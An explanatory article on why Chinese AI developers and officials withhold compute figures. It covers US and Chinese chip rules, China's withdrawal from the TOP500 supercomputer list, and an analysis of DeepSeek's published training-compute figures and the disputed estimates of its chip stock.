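# Why Chinese AI developers and officials rarely disclose their computing power, and what that means for compute transparency

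## What is not disclosed, and the rules on both sides

Chinese companies are among the leading publishers of open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax and their competitors often release a technical report with the weights, and some of these reports describe the model's architecture and training method in great detail. But the developers seldom state how many AI chips they have, where the chips came from, or how much computation a model took to train, and Chinese officials seldom provide this information either.

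American developers also withhold this kind of information. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose the hardware or training compute used for GPT-4 when it released the model in 2023. But Chinese developers also face restrictions from both governments. US export controls limit which chips suppliers may sell or rent to them, and Chinese officials discourage them from buying even the foreign chips that the US allows. Both governments have changed their policies several times since 2022, so a purchase that was lawful one year could be unlawful the next.

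### Stock, training compute and provenance

People arguing about "how much compute" a Chinese company has often mean different things. Its *compute stock* is the AI chips it owns or can use at a given time, including rented ones. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. *Chip provenance* is a chip's make and how the user obtained the chip or access to it. A company can accurately disclose one of these without revealing the other two.

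Suppose a developer releases a model with 40 billion active parameters and reports that it trained the model on 15 trillion tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. "Active" matters because many current models send each token through only part of the network, and only the parameters in that part do any work on it. Outsiders then estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

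A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication. Passing a token forward through the network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP, which brings the total to the 6 in the formula. For the model in the example, the answer is 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This leaves out failed runs, earlier, smaller experiments, and much of the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates large amounts of text to learn from, so the figure is closer to a minimum for the developer's total compute than to a full count.

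Some developers report GPU-hours instead. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. Converting between the two units requires the chip's peak speed and an assumption about utilisation, the share of that peak the training run achieves. Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, which is plausible for a large run, it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the example model needs roughly 2.5 million GPU-hours.

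A training run's GPU-hours are not enough to work out how many chips the developer has, where they are or how it got them. The same run could take 2,000 H100s 53 days or 10,000 H100s ten and a half days. The developer may own another 50,000 chips that it was using to answer users' questions at the time. The chips may be in Hangzhou or Malaysia, and the developer may have bought them from an authorised seller, rented them or got them from a smuggler. DeepSeek made this kind of partial disclosure when it published the GPU-hours for its V3 model but not an inventory of its chips.

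Developers may also disclose only part of their hardware's origin. Mahadik (2026) reports that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also builds AI models, trained its LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, so the phrase identifies the type of hardware but not its maker.

Analysts convert stocks that mix several kinds of chip into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, used this unit when it projected that Chinese firms would have overseas access to the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026. Before the latest US rules, it expected 2.8 million at the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. The unit is convenient but rather crude, because it ignores memory and the speed at which chips exchange data.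 That speed matters a great deal when thousands of chips train one model together.

The table lists the chips that come up most often. Except for the Ascend 950, speeds are rounded peaks for 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for such comparisons. Ascend is Huawei's family of AI chips. Published figures for the 910B and 910C vary, so those two rows are approximate.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | H100-equivalents | Status for buyers in China |
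|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 0.3 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H100 | 989 | 1 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 989 | 1 | Designed for China under the 2022 rule; licence needed since the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 148 | 0.15 | Designed for China under the 2023 rule; licence needed since April 2025; cleared for sale in mid-2025; shipments stopped by November 2026 |
| H200 | 989 | 1 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case licences; shipments stopped by November 2026 |
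| B200 / GB200 | 2,250 / 2,500 per GPU | 2.3 / 2.5 | No US approval for sale to China |
| Ascend 910B | about 320 | 0.3 | Chinese-designed, on sale in China |
| Ascend 910C | about 800 | 0.8 | Chinese-designed, on sale in China |
| Ascend 950 | 1,000 (8-bit) | not comparable | Chinese-designed, Huawei's 2026 generation |

The first five rows after the A100's cover two generations of Nvidia chips. The H100, H800, H20 and H200 are Hopper chips, and the B200 and GB200 are Blackwell chips. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory.

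### What Washington has restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rule required a licence to export a chip to China if it was both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to avoid the licence requirement by giving it the arithmetic speed of an H100 but slower links to other chips.

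BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, which relates a chip's processing power to its size, and extended licensing to 43 countries to catch shipments through third parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The H800 now needed a licence, as did any controlled chip bound for a company headquartered in China, even if it was being delivered to Singapore. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed.

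In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for the H20 too. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge over the controls, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The government then cleared the H20 for the Chinese market around mid-2025.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era scheme of worldwide licences and country quotas. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes an accompanying warning from BIS that suppliers should treat the training of AI models for Chinese-headquartered companies in rented data centres as a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use. A foreign firm that did such training could end up on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that may receive controlled US goods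 only under licence.

The largest loosening came in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that BIS put this into a rule on 15 January 2026, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The conditions capped shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity that went to US customers, required third-party testing in the United States, and imposed a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By May, the Commerce Department had reportedly cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly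 allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, which cites Reuters.

Some deliveries followed. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, though it did not report the H200's share separately. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping such chips to China, and gave no reason. Nvidia also asked for permission to sell Blackwell to China, but the administration did not agree, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

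Separate controls cover Chinese companies outside China. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that exporters still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, wherever the firm operated. The requirement dated from November 2023, but companies had asked whether it still applied because BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes. The guidance also allowed data centres that might already hold unlicensed chips to keep using them "until further notice", as quoted in Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).

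None of this settled whether a Chinese company could rent the chips it could not buy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that the regulations do not cover providers of computing capacity, because they ship nothing to their customers. Chinese firms began renting on a large scale. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, estimates that roughly 30% of their AI computing power is overseas.

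The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company a "significant volume" of computing power. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media. It also adds licence requirements for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies, and formally ends the Diffusion Rule.

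BIS set the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit corresponds to about 750 H100s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A B200 scores 36,000, which is probably why VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The example model from earlier would take around 140 days to train on 750 H100s, which is slow but possible. The limit applies to linked data centres together, so a customer cannot avoid it just by spreading one job over several linked sites.

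BIS now says that renting to Chinese companies has been a violation since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which is openly sarcastic about the claim. WilmerHale reads the rule as a significant exception to the older advice, which would make it new law. Whichever view prevails, a developer that rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia in 2025 and thought this was lawful can no longer be sure that the US government agrees.

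The rule was still in force on 1 December 2026, when Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) summarised it and added the United Arab Emirates to the destinations that need a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The House of Representatives has passed a Remote Access Security Act that would give such controls a firmer basis in statute, but the Senate had not passed it by late November. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the Chinese account of Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did not mention chips, though Trump suggested in an interview that week that Blackwell sales might be possible in two or three years.

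### What Beijing has restricted

The Chinese restrictions are harder to date and quote than published US regulations because officials have conveyed many of them to companies as private guidance. Outsiders know of them largely through reporters' unnamed sources, so the evidence for them is weaker, even where several outlets agree.

After Trump's decision on the H200, two Chinese ministries called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked how many of the chips they expected to need and what for. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* attributes this to The Information, whose sources also described a plan to make imports depend on purchases of Chinese chips. If the account is right, companies that publish nothing about their demand for chips report it to the state when asked.

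China's position on imports then changed several times. In January 2026 Reuters reported that China had agreed to let in several hundred thousand H200s. The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reports that in late February Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors the company did not know whether China would allow any imports. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, later said that Nvidia had clearance from both governments. By May, buyers with US approval had pulled back after guidance from Chinese officials. Reuters reported that in early November around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the preceding months.

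The usual explanation for this is that officials want to build up the domestic chip industry. Engadget also reports that Chinese officials fear H200s could arrive with hidden vulnerabilities, because every chip has to pass through US territory so that Washington can collect its 25%.

State-funded data centres face the strictest rules. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2025 that Chinese authorities had told new state-funded projects to use only domestic AI chips, and had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a draft five-year plan from June 2026 also favours domestic technology, which would make up 80% of the technology in a national network of AI data centres costing about $295 billion.

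### Two governments to hide from

US and Chinese restrictions together leave few chips, if any, that a Chinese developer could name without some risk. If a developer has Blackwell chips in China, someone in the supply chain may have breached US export controls. H200s can be legal under US rules but still unwelcome to the Chinese government. It favors Ascend chips, but BIS has warned that using them may violate US rules.

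The American risk is real. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official alleged that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and said he or she expected the company to remove technical traces of American hardware, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official would not say how the government knew, and DeepSeek did not respond, so the claim is unconfirmed. But such statements give companies an obvious reason not to describe their hardware in their papers. The US government added more than 80 companies, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List in 2025.

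Naming a data centre abroad has become risky too. Singh, citing CNBC, reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that since the November rule, chip sellers have told cloud providers to drop Chinese customers if they want to keep buying Nvidia processors. A Chinese developer that thanked its Malaysian data centre in a technical report would put at risk both the data centre's chip supply and its own access to computing power.

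On the Chinese side, the risk of disclosure is more political than legal. The country's top AI labs still use Nvidia hardware for their flagship models despite the official push for domestic chips, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. A lab that says it trained on Nvidia chips publicly admits that it has not followed the official line, when it may need an import approval from the same officials. This is an inference from the labs' incentives. Officials who have asked the big companies for their chip orders presumably know much of this already, so labs may stay silent more to avoid public embarrassment than to avoid discovery.

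These risks differ across the three kinds of information. A training compute total in FLOP reveals little, because a developer could have done the same computation on any of the chips in the table. Disclosing a large stock of chips can prompt questions about how the company got them, and disclosing their provenance would settle those questions. The model name alone does not show whether a chip like the H800 was bought lawfully, because a purchase in the summer of 2023 was lawful and an unlicensed one a year later was not. If developers stay silent because they fear either government, they should be most willing to publish training compute and least willing to publish where their chips came from.

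## China's withdrawal from the TOP500 supercomputer list

Through the 2010s, Chinese institutions eagerly published their computing power and competed for places on the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers that appears every June and November. The ranking began in 1993 as a one-off exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Owners take part voluntarily by running a standard benchmark and sending the organisers the result.

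The benchmark, High Performance Linpack, measures how fast a machine solves a very large set of simultaneous equations in 64-bit arithmetic, a more precise format than AI needs. Solving n equations takes about ⅔n³ operations, and dividing that by the running time gives the speed. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives n as 37,647,359 for the machine that now leads the list, which ran at 2.198 exaflop/s (one exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second), so the run must have taken about four and a half hours. A TOP500 entry also gives the machine's site and normally its processor, core count and network, so it reveals part of the owner's compute stock and often something about where the chips came from.

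Much of what outsiders know about China's absence from the TOP500 list comes through Jack Dongarra, a University of Tennessee computer scientist who co-founded the list. He says in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* that a place in the top ten used to be "a trophy a country had to boast about". China led 11 of the 20 lists from 2010 to 2019, according to *Supercomputing becoming a 'covert war?'* (2024), an editorial in the Communist Party tabloid Global Times. By 2017, China had 202 machines on the list and the United States had 143, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*.

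### Sanctions and the end of new entries

In 2013 Tianhe-2, a machine from China's National University of Defence Technology, took first place on the TOP500 from a US national laboratory. Two years later the US government stopped Intel from selling chips for Tianhe-2's upgrade, and put the university and three national supercomputing centres on the Entity List. China kept submitting machines after these restrictions. In 2016 the national centre in Wuxi entered Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors and held first place through 2017.

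China then announced prototypes of three exascale machines (capable of more than one exaflop/s), one each from the Sunway team, the Tianhe team and Sugon, a Beijing manufacturer. In June 2019 the US Commerce Department added Sugon, three of its affiliates and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology to the Entity List. According to MIT Technology Review's *Supercomputing's just become the latest front in the US-China trade war*, the department said Sugon had acknowledged having military customers, and the Chinese army owns the institute. The department added seven more supercomputing organisations in April 2021, including the national centres in Wuxi and Shenzhen. The US government accused the seven of supporting "destabilizing" military modernisation.

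Sources disagree about when China stopped submitting. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) says 2017, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says around 2021, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) says 2023. These dates probably describe different stages of a gradual withdrawal. A listed machine stays on the list until 500 others are faster, so China still had 173 entries in June 2022, more than any other country, but its newest and largest machines were missing. That month, an unnamed Chinese scientist said submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of trade friction with the US, according to South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. But Dongarra said in 2023 that some Chinese builders were still entering their computers.

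### What outsiders learned anyway

OceanLight (the successor to TaihuLight) and Tianhe-3 were missing from the list, but both appeared in papers competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific work on supercomputers. Researchers who compete for the prize want credit for using a very large machine well, so they have to say a good deal about it.

Dongarra also heard about the machines directly. In *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, he told Ling after a 2023 workshop in Beijing that three exascale machines might already be running. He said researchers outside China had a general idea of the machines' design and capabilities from papers, but the Chinese teams "have not run the benchmarks". A year later, he told the Wall Street Journal that the Chinese had faster machines but had not submitted the results. This implies that they had run the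 benchmarks, but it is unclear whether he had learned of such runs since 2023 or was speaking loosely.

Without a benchmark result, outsiders had to make rough estimates. Some US experts believed the new Sunway machine had 39 million cores, about four times as many as Frontier, then the fastest American system, and might be faster than Frontier. But core counts are a poor guide to speed. The Chinese machine that leads the list today has only about 30% more cores than TaihuLight, but its benchmark result is almost 24 times higher.

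China's own Top 100 list does not provide the missing information. The edition that insideHPC examined included none of the exascale machines, and an earlier edition listed its top system without a name or operator.

### One machine returns

On 23 June 2026, a Chinese machine called LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place. It reached 2.198 exaflop/s, over 20% more than the previous leader, the American machine El Capitan. LineShine uses Chinese-designed processors and no GPUs.

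LineShine reveals little about China's AI computing power. Dongarra's report puts its theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic at about 11 exaflop/s, equivalent to roughly 11,000 H100s. Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer known in March 2025, already had 200,000 Hopper chips. LineShine came fourth on a TOP500 benchmark that allows lower-precision arithmetic, which is closer to AI work.

The disclosure is also selective. The designers published the machine's speed, core count, network and power consumption, but Dongarra notes that they did not name the processor's manufacturer or manufacturing process. Tom's Hardware reports that one research firm attributes the chip to Huawei, but nobody has confirmed this. Lockwood's account of the Hamburg conference where the list came out, *ISC'26 recap* (2026), notes that one paper on LineShine precisely specifies the memory of a different Chinese exascale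 machine but says only that LineShine has "DDR memory".

LineShine was still first on the next list, published on 16 November, but "No other big system from China was reported" (TOP500, 2026). Only 27 systems on the whole list were new, the lowest number ever, so turnover was slow everywhere. Slow turnover does not explain why OceanLight and Tianhe-3 were still missing, because both had been running for years.

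### Counting AI supercomputers without the TOP500

Most large AI systems belong to companies that never had much interest in the TOP500. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) tried to count these systems from public sources and tested whether growing Chinese secrecy had made the count unreliable.

The paper's dataset covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. To qualify, a system needed AI chips and at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time it started running. The researchers ran automated Google searches over consecutive 12-day windows, used a language model to identify possible systems in more than 20,000 web pages, and added entries from the TOP500 and other compilations. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong. The paper withholds the analysts' method because Chinese websites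 cited in earlier public reports had since lost content or begun serving malware.

Fewer Chinese systems entered the dataset in 2021 and 2022, but the number rose again in 2024. Pilz and colleagues compared the combined 16-bit performance of their Chinese systems with a national total from the market research firm IDC. The first three columns of figures in the table are theirs, and the last column divides each year's growth in their total by the growth in IDC's.

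| End of year | Dataset total (10¹⁹ FLOP per second) | IDC total (10¹⁹ FLOP per second) | Coverage | Coverage of the year's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.05 | 7.5 | 14% | n/a |
| 2021 | 1.88 | 15.5 | 12% | 10% |
| 2022 | 3.46 | 26.0 | 13% | 15% |
| 2023 | 4.18 | 41.7 | 10% | 5% |
| 2024 | 14.6 | 72.5 | 20% | 34% |

Pilz and colleagues conclude that secrecy had only a limited effect on their coverage of China's computing power, which stayed between 10% and 20%, about the same as their estimate for the United States. This seems fair for total performance, but in 2023, the first full year after the October 2022 export controls, they found only about a twentieth of the computing power that China added according to IDC. A few large systems could account for both that low share and the jump in 2024, so the 2023 figure is weak evidence. The comparison also starts in 2020, so it has no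 baseline from before the sanctions. If secrecy reduced IDC's count too, the ratio would not show it.

The dataset covers chips much less well than performance. It contains about 2,000 of the more than 200,000 H800s and A800s (the A800 is a similar export version of the A100) that Chinese companies are thought to have bought. It includes about 3% of the Hopper chips that public estimates attribute to ByteDance and none of those attributed to Tencent. Pilz and colleagues say that Chinese announcements often leave out the type and number of chips. Some American companies' chips are missing too, including all the H100s that public reports attribute to Apple and Amazon's cloud division. But Chinese owners seem more willing to announce a system's total performance than its chips, as one would expect if the sensitive part were where the chips came from.

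### Did sanctions cause the silence?

Pilz and colleagues write that Chinese supercomputer announcements frequently led to US sanctions, and that this probably caused China to release less information. insideHPC calls fear of further sanctions the consensus theory. China's Global Times complains that companies that do well on the list risk being blacklisted. At the Hamburg conference, James Lin, vice director of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's supercomputing centre, showed a slide that matched Chinese TOP500 entries to institutions on the Entity List. Lockwood took the slide to mean that the US had turned the ranking into a "hitlist".

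The first half of this explanation, that publication led to sanctions, is weaker than Lin's slide suggests. The organisations on the slide ranked high, but they were also among China's largest supercomputing institutions, and several had military ties, which the US government cited as its reason for the sanctions. Isolating the effect of the TOP500 would require comparing them with similar organisations that never submitted results. The delays also weaken the theory, since the Wuxi centre took first place in June 2016 and went on the Entity List almost five years later. The sanctions fit the exascale programme better, because by April 2021 they covered all three teams building prototypes. Washington could have learned about that programme from China's own announcements, without the TOP500.

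The second half, that sanctions led to silence, has better support. The largest new machines stopped appearing after the 2019 and 2021 additions, and a Chinese scientist at the time blamed the dispute with the US. But the 2015 sanctions had no such effect, and the organisations behind OceanLight and Tianhe-3 were already on the Entity List by the time those machines were running. Disclosure therefore put the organisations at little further risk, though it could still hurt their suppliers. *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022), a Voice of America article, reported concern about whether Chinese supercomputers used chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which the US could press to stop making them. Dongarra guessed in 2023 that China having the world's fastest computer might lead the US to restrict the flow of technology into the country in general.

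A laboratory might well accept that risk to the country in exchange for first place, but a ministry might not, and some evidence suggests that the laboratories were not free to choose. Dongarra told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese colleagues had said they were not permitted to submit. In 2026 people in China told him that LineShine had no government funding, so its designers felt they could enter it, according to a New York Times report that Lockwood quotes. Lockwood also heard that the designers had to fight officials for permission. All of this is second-hand, and no written order has become public. The funding claim is also a little hard to reconcile with Shenzhen Government Online's report that the machine is housed in a national centre whose director, Lu Yutong, led the design.

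If the funding claim is true, though, a rule against submitting state-funded machines would explain why LineShine is on the list and OceanLight is not. Fear of sanctions does not explain the difference, since the Shenzhen centre had been on the Entity List for five years when it entered LineShine, and both machines use Chinese-designed processors. Vanity might also explain it, because OceanLight is older and would attract American attention without taking first place.

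Two other explanations account for less of the withdrawal. Tom's Hardware attributes part of the fall in Chinese entries to the loss of access to new hardware. That may be right for ordinary machines, but it doesn't explain the absence of exascale machines that already existed. The TOP500 has also lost some of its importance as computing has moved to large cloud companies, and Reuters notes that most American cloud companies do not submit either. But US national laboratories kept submitting, and Chinese scientists kept writing prize papers about machines that their institutions would not submit.

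Even if officials ordered the withdrawal, their motive would still be unclear. They may have wanted to avoid more sanctions, or they may have considered the machines too sensitive to publicise under China's secrecy rules. The prize papers make a complete ban on information about the machines unlikely. US officials could read those papers, so keeping the machines off the list did more to limit publicity than to hide their existence.

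## DeepSeek's published training run and its disputed chip stock

In December 2024, while China's supercomputing centres were withholding their benchmark results, the Hangzhou AI company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours, worth about $5.6 million. Newspapers around the world repeated the compute figure. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and its app soon led Apple's US download chart. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, partly because investors feared that good models would no longer need so many chips.

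Some people who thought $5.6 million was implausibly low said that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips it could not talk about. They may be right, but that wouldn't contradict the $5.6 million, which is the cost of a training run and not of the company's chip stock. Much of the argument since has come from treating the two figures as if they measured the same thing.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V3

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 out of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had been buying AI chips for several years. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is unusually specific for any AI developer, Chinese or otherwise. It lists the chip used (Nvidia's H800), the size of the cluster (2,048 chips) and the GPU-hours for each stage of training. The table shows these alongside the equivalent figures for R1, which DeepSeek did not publish until September 2025.

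| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero (experimental forerunner of R1) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1 total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

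Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes it into something that follows instructions.

DeepSeek calculated the dollar column by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed H800 rental price of $2 an hour, so the famous $5.6 million figure adds no information beyond the GPU-hours. DeepSeek also wrote that the total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which are trial runs that change or remove one component of a model to see what difference it makes. The 5,000 hours of post-training look small partly because V3 picked up some of its reasoning ability from the outputs of a model in the R1 series. The table's V3 rows presumably do not include the cost of training that model.

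DeepSeek identified its chips as H800s but disclosed nothing else about where they came from, including whether it bought them before the October 2023 rule.

### Checking the figures

V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek says it pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

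Dividing 2.788 million GPU-hours by 2,048 chips gives 1,361 hours, or about 57 days. Pre-training accounts for 54 of those days, consistent with DeepSeek's statement that this stage took less than two months.

A more useful check is whether the chips could have done that much work in the time. Doing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.664 million GPU-hours requires about 343 trillion operations per second from each chip, roughly 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. That is ordinary for a large training run. It may be on the low side, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format that the H800 handles twice as fast, although the H800's slower links to other chips would have reduced its speed.

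If the training run had taken ten times as many hours as DeepSeek reported, the chips would have been working at 3.5% of their peak, which is hard to believe of a team that rewrote much of its training software to get more out of them. DeepSeek could still have understated the hours if its token count is also false. Outsiders can count V3's parameters because the weights are public, but they must rely on DeepSeek for the figure of 14.8 trillion tokens.

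*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies cost formulas to V3 and estimates that training took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, about 10% fewer hours than DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is about half of DeepSeek's, almost entirely because it assumes a lower price per GPU-hour. The similar GPU-hour totals lend some support to DeepSeek's figure, but the estimate isn't fully independent because the formulas use the model size DeepSeek reported.

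Comparisons with American models made the run look stranger than it was. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours with the 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or slightly lower ability that Meta trained on H100s. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and the two companies trained on similar amounts of text. Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute for Llama, which, divided by its GPU-hours, also works out to about 35% of the chips' peak speed. DeepSeek therefore got about as much arithmetic out of each GPU-hour as Meta did, and saved money by designing a model that needs far less arithmetic per token. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* rightly treats this achievement as algorithmic progress, and it explains V3's low GPU-hour total without any need for hidden chips.

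### R1 and the Nature paper

The first version of the R1 paper, in January 2025, gave no compute figures. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that R1 must have taken a great deal of computation, both to generate synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning. It also argued that DeepSeek left the figure out because publishing it would have shown that the company had more GPUs than its public story implied.

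A revised, peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in Nature in September 2025, with the missing training figures in its supplementary material. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours and R1 on the same number for about 80. At the usual rate of $2 per GPU-hour, and including the cost of the fine-tuning data, the total was $294,000. DeepSeek also said it had used A100s for preparatory experiments on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model. Reuters reported that this was the first time the company had acknowledged owning A100s.

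If these figures are accurate, the SemiAnalysis explanation for the earlier silence was wrong. R1 needed only about 5% of V3's GPU-hours, and 512 chips is a quarter of the cluster DeepSeek had already described, so publishing the numbers in January would have revealed nothing about a larger stock. The R1 figures, like those for V3, exclude the experiments that came before the successful runs. Peer reviewers can ask for missing numbers, but they don't inspect data centres, so the GPU-hours in Nature are still self-reported.

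Turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, which some headlines presented as the cost of building R1. A fair total for the published runs, including V3's, is nearer $5.9 million.

DeepSeek took little risk in mentioning A100s. According to Patel and colleagues, High-Flyer invested in 10,000 of them in 2021, before any US controls on such chips, and DeepSeek's engineers had already described a cluster of that size in a 2024 paper. Chinese buyers could once legally obtain both of the chips that DeepSeek named in its accounts of V3 and R1. These accounts therefore don't show whether DeepSeek used only those chips or left out others that it could not safely mention.

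### Who said DeepSeek had 50,000 chips

The best-known claim came from Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data for AI developers. He told CNBC in January 2025 that, as he understood it, DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of US export controls. He gave no source. If he was right that the chips were H100s, DeepSeek had obtained a very large number of restricted chips.

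He may have been repeating a number from Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, and changing the chip. Patel had posted in November 2024 that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips, a family that includes the H800 and H20 as well as the H100. At the end of January 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that 50,000 Hoppers were not 50,000 H100s "as some have claimed". They estimated that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, with "orders for many more H20's". That would leave about 30,000 H20s, but this figure is inferred by subtraction and may include chips that DeepSeek had ordered but not yet received.

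The breakdown narrows the accusation against DeepSeek to about 10,000 H100s, a fifth of Wang's number, which it could not have imported under the rules without a licence. DeepSeek could have acquired the H800s and H20s lawfully. Patel and colleagues attribute the size of DeepSeek's cluster mainly to slow export controls, not smuggling.

SemiAnalysis also puts DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. Elsewhere in the same article, it says it is confident only that hardware spending was well above $500 million. The two statements are compatible, but the threefold gap suggests that much of the estimate is modelling. The article describes the chip counts as what its analysts "believe" and refers readers to a commercial product for the detail. SemiAnalysis has good contacts in the chip supply chain, so its estimate deserves more weight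 than Wang's remark, though it still comes from a single firm.
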